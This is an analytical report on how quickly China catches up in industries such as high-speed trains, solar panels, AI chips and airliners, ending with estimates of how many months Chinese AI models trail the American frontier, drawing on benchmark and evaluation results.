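Supporters of the controls can point out that the controls denied SMIC the EUV machines TSMC used to get past 7 nm. Epoch AI expects that without them, SMIC will remain at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least 2030, with about half the transistor density of TSMC's leading process throughout. SMIC was already behind before 2019, so the controls cannot explain the whole lag.

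Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the months before the 2024 export controls took effect. Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo, despite a ban on such sales. Huawei's AI chips have relied heavily on both the foreign HBM and the TSMC wafers, and Epoch AI expects the stockpiles to run out in 2026.

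CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the export controls should stay. It calculates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It adds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would not reach half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's figures support a gap that large only if Huawei has to rely entirely on Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

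Opponents reply that the controls give Chinese suppliers the customers they never had. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack", as China-US Focus reports, and Nvidia officials made much the same argument. There is evidence for this view as well:

- Beijing increased its support for the industry in response to American pressure, according to American Affairs.
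- The Chinese memory maker CXMT is moving into HBM. Epoch AI cites forecasts that the capacity it devotes to HBM will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028.
- DeepSeek has been writing software for Huawei's chips. In Shan and Patel (2026), *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, this is a trade between a company that can't buy enough computing power and one that has no leading AI lab to test its chips.

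However, China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the export controls, so selling it more of them would hardly have ended the effort, though it might have slowed it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

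For AI chips, the evidence so far favours supporters of the controls. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill. It has shelved a worldwide launch of its AI chips because of demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). More customers would do little to raise its output while it lacks memory and modern chipmaking machines. Protection probably matters more to Chinese makers of those machines, because SMIC had little reason to try an unproven Chinese lithography machine when it could buy any model from ASML. If the Chinese machines improve enough, the controls will have helped create an industry that makes the controls ineffective, but this is unlikely before the 2030s.

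### Huawei's Ascend chips against Nvidia's

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. To add up different models, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips, first shipped in 2022, that would have the same peak computing power. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
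| H100-equivalents produced | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip, in quadrillion low-precision operations a second | 2 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 (B300) |

Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Its Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 in most AI work, which puts Huawei about four years behind. Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030.

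Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest use stockpiled or smuggled memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Chinese memory production grew 18-fold by the end of 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

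The comparison looks better for Huawei in some respects. At an assumed price of $20,000, the most capable version of the Ascend 950 can, per dollar, move as much data to and from memory as Nvidia's B300, but do less than a third as many calculations. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system. It plans systems of 8,192 chips this year, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, though data travels more slowly between distant chips in the larger system.

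In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They counted the cooling units on Horinger's roofs in satellite images, estimated from these how much power the computers could use, and then worked out which Ascend chips Huawei could have installed. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. They found just two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger.

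Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power demand of the site's computers at 170 megawatts, which works out to about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. An Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell chips provides about 180 H100-equivalents and draws roughly 0.13 megawatts, so it delivers nearly three times as much computing per megawatt. Nvidia's true advantage is somewhat smaller, because the Horinger figure includes storage and other equipment. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency raises its costs more than it limits what it can build.

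### DeepSeek on Ascend

Switching to unfamiliar chips is harder for training an AI model than for serving it to users. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and returned to Nvidia chips.

Huawei's Ascend chips have done better at serving models to users. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips and said that the system was already handling substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour sample. Users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token (a word or part of a word), and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. The task was easier because most of the text in the requests was already in the system's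 memory from earlier ones. DeepSeek's figures show that Ascend chips can serve a modern model quickly, but not how many chips it needed or what share of its users they served.

DeepSeek seems ready to rely much more on Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing people familiar with the plans, describes a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend chips. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

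### Milestones reached and missed

| Milestone | Approximate date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1997–99 | Huajing and Hua Hong start production with foreign processes |
| Home-market majority | Not reached | Foreign companies still supply most of the chips China uses |
| Parity | 2022 in flash memory only | YMTC sells flash chips as advanced as any foreign ones |
| Leadership | Not reached | TSMC leads in logic, the Korean companies in HBM and ASML in lithography |

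China has not reached parity in advanced logic chips in the 36 years since Project 908 began. The first copy could be dated to 1965, when Chinese scientists made a simple integrated circuit only about seven years after the first American one. By that measure, China's lag has changed little in six decades.

Huawei now plans to increase transistor density without EUV machines by stacking two or more layers of logic, a method it calls LogicFolding. Its 2026 phone chip already does this in part, and Huawei reports 54 per cent more transistors in the same area. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both dies must work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of all pairs of phone dies would work, but only 1 to 2 per cent of pairs of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030, about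 two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made with a far denser process.

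## How long each industry took and why the speeds differ

China took four years to get from its first licensed high-speed train to one as fast as any foreign train in service. It took 23 years to catch up in telecommunications equipment. It still has not caught up in advanced logic chips, 29 years after its first modern chip plant opened.

| Industry | First copy | Home-market majority | Parity | Leadership | Years from first copy to parity | Years from first copy to leadership |
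|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | 2006 | 2007–08 | 2010 | 2017 | 4 | 11 |
| Electric cars | 2008 | Early 2010s | 2020 | 2023 | 12 | 15 |
| Internet platforms | 1999 | About 2006 | 2013 | 2018–20 | 14 | 19–21 |
| Solar panels | 2002 | About 2010 | 2022 | 2022 | 20 | 20 |
| Telecommunications equipment | 1986 | 2009 | 2009 | 2017–18 | 23 | 31–32 |
| Advanced logic chips | 1997 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | 29 so far | 29 so far |

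The five industries that reached parity took a median of 14 years to do so and about 20 years to lead. Chips have not reached parity and have already taken longer than any of the five, so including them raises the median time to parity to 17 years, no matter when they reach it.

In four of the five industries, Chinese companies won most of the home market before their products matched the best foreign ones. The gap was two or three years in trains and about twelve years in solar panels.

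China also seems to be catching up faster than it used to. The three industries it entered before 2000 took 14, 23 and more than 29 years to reach parity, while the three it entered later took 4, 12 and 20. Better engineers, suppliers and universities probably explain part of the difference. But an industry that China entered in 2006 can be on a list of successes today only if it reached parity within 20 years, so any such list exaggerates the acceleration.

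### When the clock starts

Measuring from China's first copy of a technology is convenient, but it often leaves out years of earlier Chinese work. Chen and Tang, for example, point out that the national research programme for 1991 to 1995 already included faster trains. Another option is to start from the first foreign product, such as Japan's first high-speed line in 1964 or the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The table gives the years to parity from each starting point.

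| Industry | From first copy | From first national programme or joint venture | From first foreign product |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | 4 | 19 | 46 |
| Electric cars | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Internet platforms | 14 | 14 | 17 |
| Solar panels | 20 | More than 35 | 68 |
| Telecommunications equipment | 23 | 25 | 39 |
| Advanced logic chips | 29 so far | 36 so far | 68 so far |

Trains are the fastest case by far if we count from the first copy, but only the fourth fastest if we count from the Japanese. Internet platforms had no earlier national programme, so changing the starting point barely affects their figure. Electric cars would take 36 years instead of 12 if we counted from China's first joint venture with a foreign carmaker.

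Counting from the first copy suits a forecaster who wants to know how quickly Chinese firms learn once they have the technology. The longer figures include decades when China was too poor or too isolated to compete, and those conditions no longer apply.

### What counts as catching up

The ranking also depends on how catch-up is measured. Solar took 20 years to catch up in cell efficiency but only six in output, almost as fast as trains. It was faster still in patents, since China was already filing many polysilicon patents when it made very little polysilicon.

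Judged by exports, trains look like a partial failure. In 2015 the government published Made in China 2025, a plan to make the country a leader in ten fields of manufacturing, and an official advisory body added a target for train makers to earn 40 per cent of their sales abroad by 2025. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report *Made in China 2025* (2025), written for the US Congress, puts the share at 16 per cent between 2020 and 2023. Exports of rail products fell from $5.4 billion in 2015 to $3.8 billion in 2023, partly because Chinese factories were so busy with domestic orders.

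Ranking the industries by their dependence on foreign inputs changes the order again. China's imports of railway equipment fell by 62 per cent between 2015 and 2023, and solar companies can now buy almost all their machinery from Chinese suppliers. Internet platforms, which reached parity fairly early, still rely heavily on American operating systems and programming tools.

Solar was one of the slower successes when measured by performance, which determines when anyone first reaches a new level of technology.

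### Output and research across many industries

Case histories depend on the dates a historian picks, so it helps to compare them with statistics that measure every industry the same way. ITIF's *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026) totals value added (the value of what producers make, minus the cost of the materials and services they buy) in ten advanced industries. China's share of the world total rose from 3.5 per cent in 1995 to 24.9 per cent in 2022, when the United States had 22.3 per cent. China was the largest producer in seven of the ten industries, and the United States led in software and information services, pharmaceuticals, and a category called "other transportation".

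Part of China's share of the world's advanced industries reflects the size of its economy. These industries make up a 36 per cent larger share of the Chinese economy than of the world economy, so a country of the same size with an average mix of industries would have had about 18 per cent.

The index is a poor measure of who is at the frontier. "Other transportation" combines aircraft, where China is weak, with ships and trains, where it is strong. Electronics combines phone assembly with the most advanced chips. The figures also stop in 2022 and count production by place, so a Tesla made in Shanghai is Chinese output.

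ITIF's 2024 report *China Is Rapidly Becoming a Leading Innovator in Advanced Industries* tried to judge innovation more directly. It defined innovation as bringing new products to market at scale, before other countries or at nearly the same time. By this standard, it judged Chinese firms less innovative than the Western leaders overall but already ahead in some areas, and it expected them to equal or pass Western firms in many more within about a decade. These are judgements rather than measurements, and ITIF campaigns for a stronger American response to China.

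The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) looks at research instead. Its tracker counts each country's share of the most-cited 10 per cent of papers in each technology over five years. ASPI (2024) divides credit for a paper equally among its authors, then divides each author's share among their institutions. China led in three of 64 technologies from 2003 to 2007 and in 57 from 2019 to 2023, according to Information Age's *China now leads 90pc of critical tech research*. In the 2026 update, China leads in 69 of 74 technologies.

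ASPI says the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level in a technology. For example, China ranks first in research on advanced aircraft engines, as e-mc2.gr's *China leads research in 90% of crucial technologies* notes, but no Chinese engine powers a large airliner in commercial service. Citations may also favour a country with many researchers who cite one another. The tracker is more useful as a sign of what Chinese companies may be able to do in ten years than as a record of what they can do now.

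### Copying speed and original ideas

Two patent studies address more directly how much a follower learns and how much it invents. One concerns the diffusion rate, φ in the catch-up model. *China's Critical Technology Surge*, García Herrero's report for the Portulans Institute, presents estimates of how quickly inventors in one region repeat breakthroughs from another.

*Radical Novelties in Critical Technologies* (García Herrero, 2026) used a large language model to compare American, European and international patent filings from 2019 to 2023. It counted a patent as a radical novelty if nothing like it had appeared in its records since 1979 and at least five later patents repeated the idea. It then measured how long similar patents took to appear elsewhere.

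Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from China's critical-tech innovation push?* (2025) reports that Chinese inventors needed about six months to repeat American or European breakthroughs in AI, while European inventors needed 18 to 24 months to repeat American or Chinese ones. It also reports that Chinese inventors were about half as fast in chips as in AI, which fits the slow progress of Chinese chipmakers.

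These delays are less informative than they look. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after the inventor files it. If a similar Chinese patent appears six months after the original, the Chinese inventors may well have filed theirs before they could read the original. They could have learned of the idea from a paper or a product, or come up with it independently, so some of what the study counts as copying may be simultaneous invention. The five-year period also leaves out slow replications, because there was little time to replicate a breakthrough from 2022. The chart of delays in the Portulans report goes no higher than 300 days, which is hard to reconcile with a delay of 18 to 24 months for Europe.

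The other study, *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (Chen and Esposito, 2026), is the best cross-industry evidence on China's own-innovation rate, λ. Chen and Esposito traced the scientific ideas behind Chinese patents by matching phrases rather than citations, because Chinese patents rarely cited papers before 2010 and tend to favour papers in Chinese. They translated the patents' titles and abstracts into English and searched for the same scientific phrases in earlier papers, which linked 6.4 million patents to 38 million papers through 2.3 million phrases.

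They then traced each phrase to the country where it first appeared in a paper. Among phrases less than ten years old when the inventor applied for the patent, the share that originated in China rose from 7 per cent in 2000 to 46 per cent in 2025, while the American share fell from 21 to 12 per cent. Among older phrases, 41 per cent came from the United States and only 3 per cent from China in 2025, and these shares had hardly changed since 2000.

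Scientists in Beijing discovered that copper could store and release charge in a certain kind of battery electrode, but the layered structure they used had reached China decades earlier. Chinese engineers improved solar cells and lithium iron phosphate batteries in much the same way, by combining new work with older imported ideas.

The method has several weaknesses. A shared phrase does not prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper, and a phrase can be new without being important. Machine translation may favour terms that Chinese scientists use. Chen and Esposito checked this with inventions patented in both countries. The share of phrases found in Chinese-produced papers was similar whether they used the Chinese text (23 per cent) or the American one (21 per cent). They assign each paper to the country of its last author. Their collection of papers ends in January 2024, so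 it misses the newest ideas behind recent patents.

Other patent research is less favorable to China. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) finds that Chinese AI patents still depend heavily on American frontier technology, while American patents depend much less on Chinese work. VoxChina's *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* reports that the average importance of Chinese patents has fallen as their number has grown. These results can all be true if China produces a rising share of the new ideas its inventors use while the most valuable ones still come from abroad.

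### Why some industries were faster

Writers on catch-up have proposed at least seven reasons why some industries caught up faster than others: the length of the technology cycle, tacit knowledge, the number of parts, willing foreign sellers, home demand, a change of technology, and chokepoints.

Lee recommends that latecomers specialise in technologies with short cycles, where knowledge goes out of date quickly, because they then have less old knowledge to master. Telecommunications and internet platforms fit this advice well, but trains and chips do not. China caught up fastest in trains, although the technology changes slowly, and has been slowest in chips, which change quickly. A short cycle seems to help only if each generation makes the leader's skills less valuable. In chipmaking, each new process instead builds on experience with the previous one.

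The number of parts explains even less. A high-speed train has more than 40,000 parts and took China four years to match, while a solar panel has very few and took 20. Whether engineers can improve the parts separately matters more. A train maker can replace a bad brake, but one mistake in a chip's long production process can ruin the whole chip.

Tacit knowledge fits the slow cases much better, but people tend to notice it only after a follower has failed, which weakens it as an explanation. The solar industry offers an independent check, because de la Tour and colleagues counted the companies selling complete production lines for each manufacturing step. China was already strong in cells and modules, where many companies sold such lines, but weak in ingots and wafers, where few did. Tacit knowledge therefore slows a follower less when several suppliers will sell machines that do the difficult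 work.

China could choose among four foreign train makers and used the competition between them to get their designs. By contrast, only one company sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only three make engines for commercial jets. The US commission likewise concludes that China did badly where a few foreign firms held the most advanced knowledge. But having many sellers is of limited use if nobody makes them share what they know. Many foreign carmakers formed joint ventures in China, and their Chinese partners learned little about engines.

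The chokepoints in chipmaking come from the same shortage of sellers. Governments can only withhold a machine effectively if few companies make it. But the lag began before the export controls, so chokepoints cannot explain all of it.

Whether anyone would buy a product while it was still inferior seems to explain the speed of catch-up better than home demand alone. Chinese villages bought simple telephone exchanges, cities bought early electric buses, and the railway ministry ordered trains from factories that were still learning. Advanced Chinese chips had few such buyers before 2019. China bought over 30 per cent of the world's chips in 2022 and still could not make the best ones, so high home demand was not enough. It was not always necessary either, since China's solar industry became the world's largest while exporting nearly everything.

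Farm machinery supports this explanation. The government subsidises Chinese tractors, but foreign brands still have about 80 per cent of the market for high-end machines because farmers trust their reliability and repair services. Cotton pickers are an exception, as Chinese models took over the home market after American restrictions cut off the supply of foreign pickers to Xinjiang, where China grows most of its cotton.

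| Case | Pace of the frontier | Several willing foreign sellers | Buyers for an inferior early product | Change of technology that devalued old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-speed trains | Slow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electric cars | Fast | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Internet platforms | Fast | Not needed | Yes | Yes, with smartphones |
| Solar panels | Slow in cell efficiency | Yes | Yes | No |
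| Telecommunications equipment | Fast | Yes, for older designs | Yes | Yes, with each generation |
| Advanced logic chips | Very fast | No | Few before 2019 | No |
| Petrol cars | Slow | Yes, but they taught little | Some, for cheap models | No |
| Airliners | Slow | For parts only | State airlines | No |

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the successes had buyers for an inferior product, though petrol cars and airliners had some too. A change of technology helped in three of the five successes but was not necessary in the other two. Overtaking was easier in trains and solar cells because the leading technology was improving slowly, but Chinese makers of petrol cars and airliners failed to catch up even though the same was true in their industries.

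This pattern is only suggestive, because it is easy to find a factor that fits eight cases once their outcomes are known. Seven yes-or-no factors can combine in 128 ways, and the eight cases cover at most eight of them.

Several of these explanations describe how easily China could learn from foreign companies, so they concern φ much more than λ. Trains, the quickest case, also had the most foreign help. A short time from first copy to parity therefore isn't evidence that China would have been equally quick without a leader to learn from.

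### Does success require one strong agency?

Chen and Tang go further, arguing that industrial policy can succeed only if a powerful "pilot agency" is able to coordinate the government's policies for an industry. Their evidence is the contrast between trains and conventional cars.

China has had several clear successes without such an agency, and one is enough to refute the claim that an agency is necessary. No agency planned the rise of Tencent or ByteDance. Solar companies led the world in output before the central government gave them much support. Huawei overtook Great Dragon, a telephone company that the state had backed.

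Electric cars are the strongest counterexample to Chen and Tang's claim that divided authority caused the failure of conventional cars, because the electric car industry developed under the same divided authority. The science ministry paid for research, the finance ministry ran the subsidies, and cities bought the buses and chose which local companies to help.

Chen and Tang say their claim applies more to complex industries that need a lot of capital and have only a few large firms. This may exclude internet platforms and the simpler steps of solar manufacturing, but it hardly excludes car batteries or mobile networks. Chen and Tang could also reply that platforms succeeded without any industrial policy, so platforms are not evidence of what makes such policy work. That is fair, but the claim would then be about policy, and we could no longer use it to predict which industries will catch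 up.

The account that treats cars as a failure ends around 2015, when China exported about 300,000 vehicles a year. Ten years later it exported about 4.5 million conventional cars, so the failure was partly reversed. A strong agency probably helped China bargain for trains, where the state was the only customer, but that was one of several ways to succeed.

### Airliners, engines and other slow cases

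The usual list of Chinese industries has five successes and one failure, and people drew it up after seeing the results. Correcting for this requires looking for industries where China tried hard and did not catch up.

Airliners are the most obvious omission. A factory in Shanghai began assembling American airliners under licence in 1987, almost two decades before China made its first licensed high-speed train. The state aircraft company COMAC planned to fly its own narrow-body airliner, the C919, in 2016 and deliver the first one in 2019. The plane first flew in 2017 and reached its first customer in 2023. COMAC delivered 13 in 2024, about 7 per cent of Chinese demand. The C919 burns more fuel than its foreign rivals and has a shorter range.

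Lack of demand did not slow COMAC, which reported 1,061 orders by September 2023, mostly from a home market dominated by state airlines. It also had foreign suppliers, including a joint venture with General Electric that provides the C919's electronics. But buying parts did not teach COMAC everything it needed to design a competitive aircraft, and regulators do not let airlines carry passengers in an aircraft until it has been shown to be safe. European regulators began assessing the C919 in 2021 and say they cannot certify it before 2028.

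The frontier in airliners was also moving slowly. Boeing still sells a much-modified version of the 737, a narrow-body airliner that first flew in 1967. A slow-moving frontier gives followers more time to catch up, but they still have to master the technology.

Engines are harder still. China makes its own engines for military jets, but airlines also need engines that are economical and run for many thousands of hours between major repairs. China hoped to have its CJ-1000A engine in commercial use by 2025, but in November of that year it was still in trials and nobody had yet tested it on a C919.

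The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes several other fields in which China missed the targets it had set for 2025 or earlier:

| Product | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-body airliners | Deliveries by 2025 | Still in detailed design |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80 per cent of the home market | About 33 per cent |
| Industrial robots | 70 per cent of the home market | 52 per cent in 2024, up from 18 per cent in 2015 |
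| High-end farm machinery | 60 per cent of the home market | About 20 per cent |
| High-value medical equipment | 70 per cent of hospital purchases | From 26 per cent for imaging to 52 per cent for life support |

Some of these may still succeed. Chinese companies' share of the home market for the most advanced machine tools rose from 8 per cent in 2018 to 16 per cent in 2022. COMAC's smaller regional jet, the C909, has done better than the C919. Chinese airlines have bought no foreign regional jets since C909 deliveries began in 2015, and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer closed its Chinese plant. Only three years have passed since the first C919 delivery, and almost every successful Chinese industry would also have looked like a failure at the same point.

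The usual list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out some clear successes. The Chinese company DJI has almost 70 per cent of the world drone market. China's share of new ships, by tonnage, rose from 5 per cent in 1999 to 53 per cent in 2024. Six of the ten largest makers of wind turbines were Chinese by 2023.

Adding slow cases lengthens the forecast. The median time to parity was 14 years for the five successes, and 17 years when chips are included. Adding petrol cars and airliners, which both went more than 30 years without reaching parity, raises it to between 20 and 23 years. If three more unfinished cases were added, such as jet engines, advanced machine tools and medical scanners, fewer than half of the industries would have reached parity, so the median could not be calculated.

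### What base rate results

A fairer success rate would use a list of industries written down before anyone knew the outcome. Made in China 2025 comes close, because the government chose its ten fields in 2015 and several organisations have since checked the results.

The Commission found that China met most of its main targets in about half of the fields. It counted electric vehicles, electrical equipment, ships, space equipment, and medicines and medical devices as successes, although China missed its targets for buying domestically made medical devices. China missed all seven aviation targets that the Commission examined.

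Other audits disagree, as the Commission's own survey of them shows:

- The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China found Chinese technological leadership in three of the ten fields.
- The Wire China counted six successes.
- Bloomberg looked at 13 technologies and judged China a world leader in five, competitive in seven and behind in one, commercial aircraft.
- The office of Marco Rubio, then a senator, saw leadership or substantial progress in every field except farm machinery.
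- The South China Morning Post counted more than 260 separate targets and found that China had met 86 per cent of them.

Much of the disagreement comes from how success is measured. Trains are one of only two fields in which Rhodium Group found strong results on all four of its measures, but the Commission does not count them among the fields that broadly met their targets, because exports fell so far short. *Was Made in China 2025 Successful*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's summary of the Rhodium audit, reports that China cut its dependence on imports largely by getting foreign companies to produce inside the country, so the reduction does not mean that Chinese companies could make the same products.

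The lowest estimate of China's success rate comes from a study of American patents described by Mises Wire. After adjusting for patent quality, the study found that China had narrowed its gap with the leaders in only two of 22 manufacturing industries over more than thirty years. This probably understates China's progress, since many Chinese companies sell mostly at home and have little need for American patents. The highest estimate, 93 per cent, would come from ASPI's latest count of research papers.

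A reasonable estimate is that China reaches the top level in about half of the industries its government makes a priority, compared with the five in six implied by the usual list. Ten fields are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the fields were independent, five successes out of ten would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 per cent.

The ten fields are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than it would be with ten independent cases. Battery makers helped carmakers, electronics companies helped drone makers, and the same banks and local governments paid for many of the factories. The fields were not a random sample either. Planners included some in which China was already strong, such as ships and trains, and gave all ten far more support than an ordinary industry would get. In semiconductors, the planners' projections assumed that Chinese companies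 were much more competitive in 2015 than they were.

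## How far Chinese AI models trail the American frontier

China has passed two of the four milestones in AI. The Beijing company Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, began releasing large language models in March 2021, less than a year after OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Chinese companies have had most of the home market from the start, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. They have not reached the other two milestones, overall parity and leadership. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and American companies have kept the lead in 2026.

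Most estimates put Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the chipmaker SMIC trails TSMC by about five years. But AI improves so quickly that a few months can separate a model that usually fails at a task from one that usually succeeds.

### From test scores to months

Analysts give each model a single score for ability and plot the best American and best Chinese scores to date as two lines against time. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or the time since the American line passed the level that the Chinese line has now reached.

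A plain average of test scores would be misleading, since tests differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the US Commerce Department, instead uses a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. If θ is a model's ability and δ is a task's difficulty, the model's chance of solving the task is

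p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. A computer finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. CAISI then rescales ability so that each extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten.

CAISI (2026) rated the ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released that April, at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A difference of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 per cent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

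Epoch AI has a similar index and repeats the calculation for every day. For example, it gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, scores 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scores 153.5. The American frontier therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level about five months before Moonshot reached it.

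The length of the lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. No Chinese model had passed o3 by the end of 2025. The lag was then more than eight months counting from the release, as Epoch AI does, or a year counting from the announcement.

### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

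Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means that the developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and run. The best American models are closed. Several estimates therefore compare open models with closed ones, which by now is almost the same as comparing China with the United States. The figures for Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, come from a pseudonymous commentator, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

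| Period or release | Chinese models | Estimate by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–25 | Best model on each day | Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | Epoch AI | 4, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | CAISI | 6 overall, 4 in hacking |
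| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first scored higher than the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

Epoch AI's four-month figure is based on a generous rule, which counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap over the same period was eight index points, and OpenAI took more than eight months to improve by that much, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Estimates of the lag from the same data therefore range from four months to more than eight.

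CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result, according to Clark's *Import AI 465* (2026). On 70 tests of narrow hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

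Kimi K3 got a much more excited reception. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites, in a ranking by the testing company Arena. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

Kimi K3 was also well behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Only a few closed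 models had finished it before.

The news since then has mostly been about delays. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release date for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It instead released GLM-5.4, an improved version of a smaller model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag behind American models at up to nine months.

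### Why leaderboards show a gap of 3 per cent

Other reports make the two countries look almost level. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) said the same report found that the gap had largely closed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

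A gap of 3 per cent and a lag of six months can both be correct, because scores on easy tests bunch near the top, where even a large difference in ability hardly shows. In CAISI's statistical model, GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 43 percentage points on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. With the same difference in ability, GPT-5.5 leads by less than 3 points on an easier task, which it solves 99.8 per cent of the time and V4 Pro 97 per cent. The actual test results follow this pattern. Both models scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, but GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent and V4 Pro 44 per cent on a test of rewriting programs in another computer language.

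The gap already varied by task in 2025. In CAISI's tests that November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on a set of school mathematics problems, 93 per cent to 92, but scored 40 per cent to GPT-5's 74 on a set of hacking challenges.

Percentages are also a poor way to compare scores on an index with no natural zero. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 has a preliminary score of 155.5 and Fable 5 has 160, a difference of less than 3 per cent. But the original GPT-4 is only 21 per cent below Fable 5, though it can do very little of what Fable 5 can. On Artificial Analysis' index, which starts at zero, the best Chinese open model was about 21 per cent behind the leader in October 2026.

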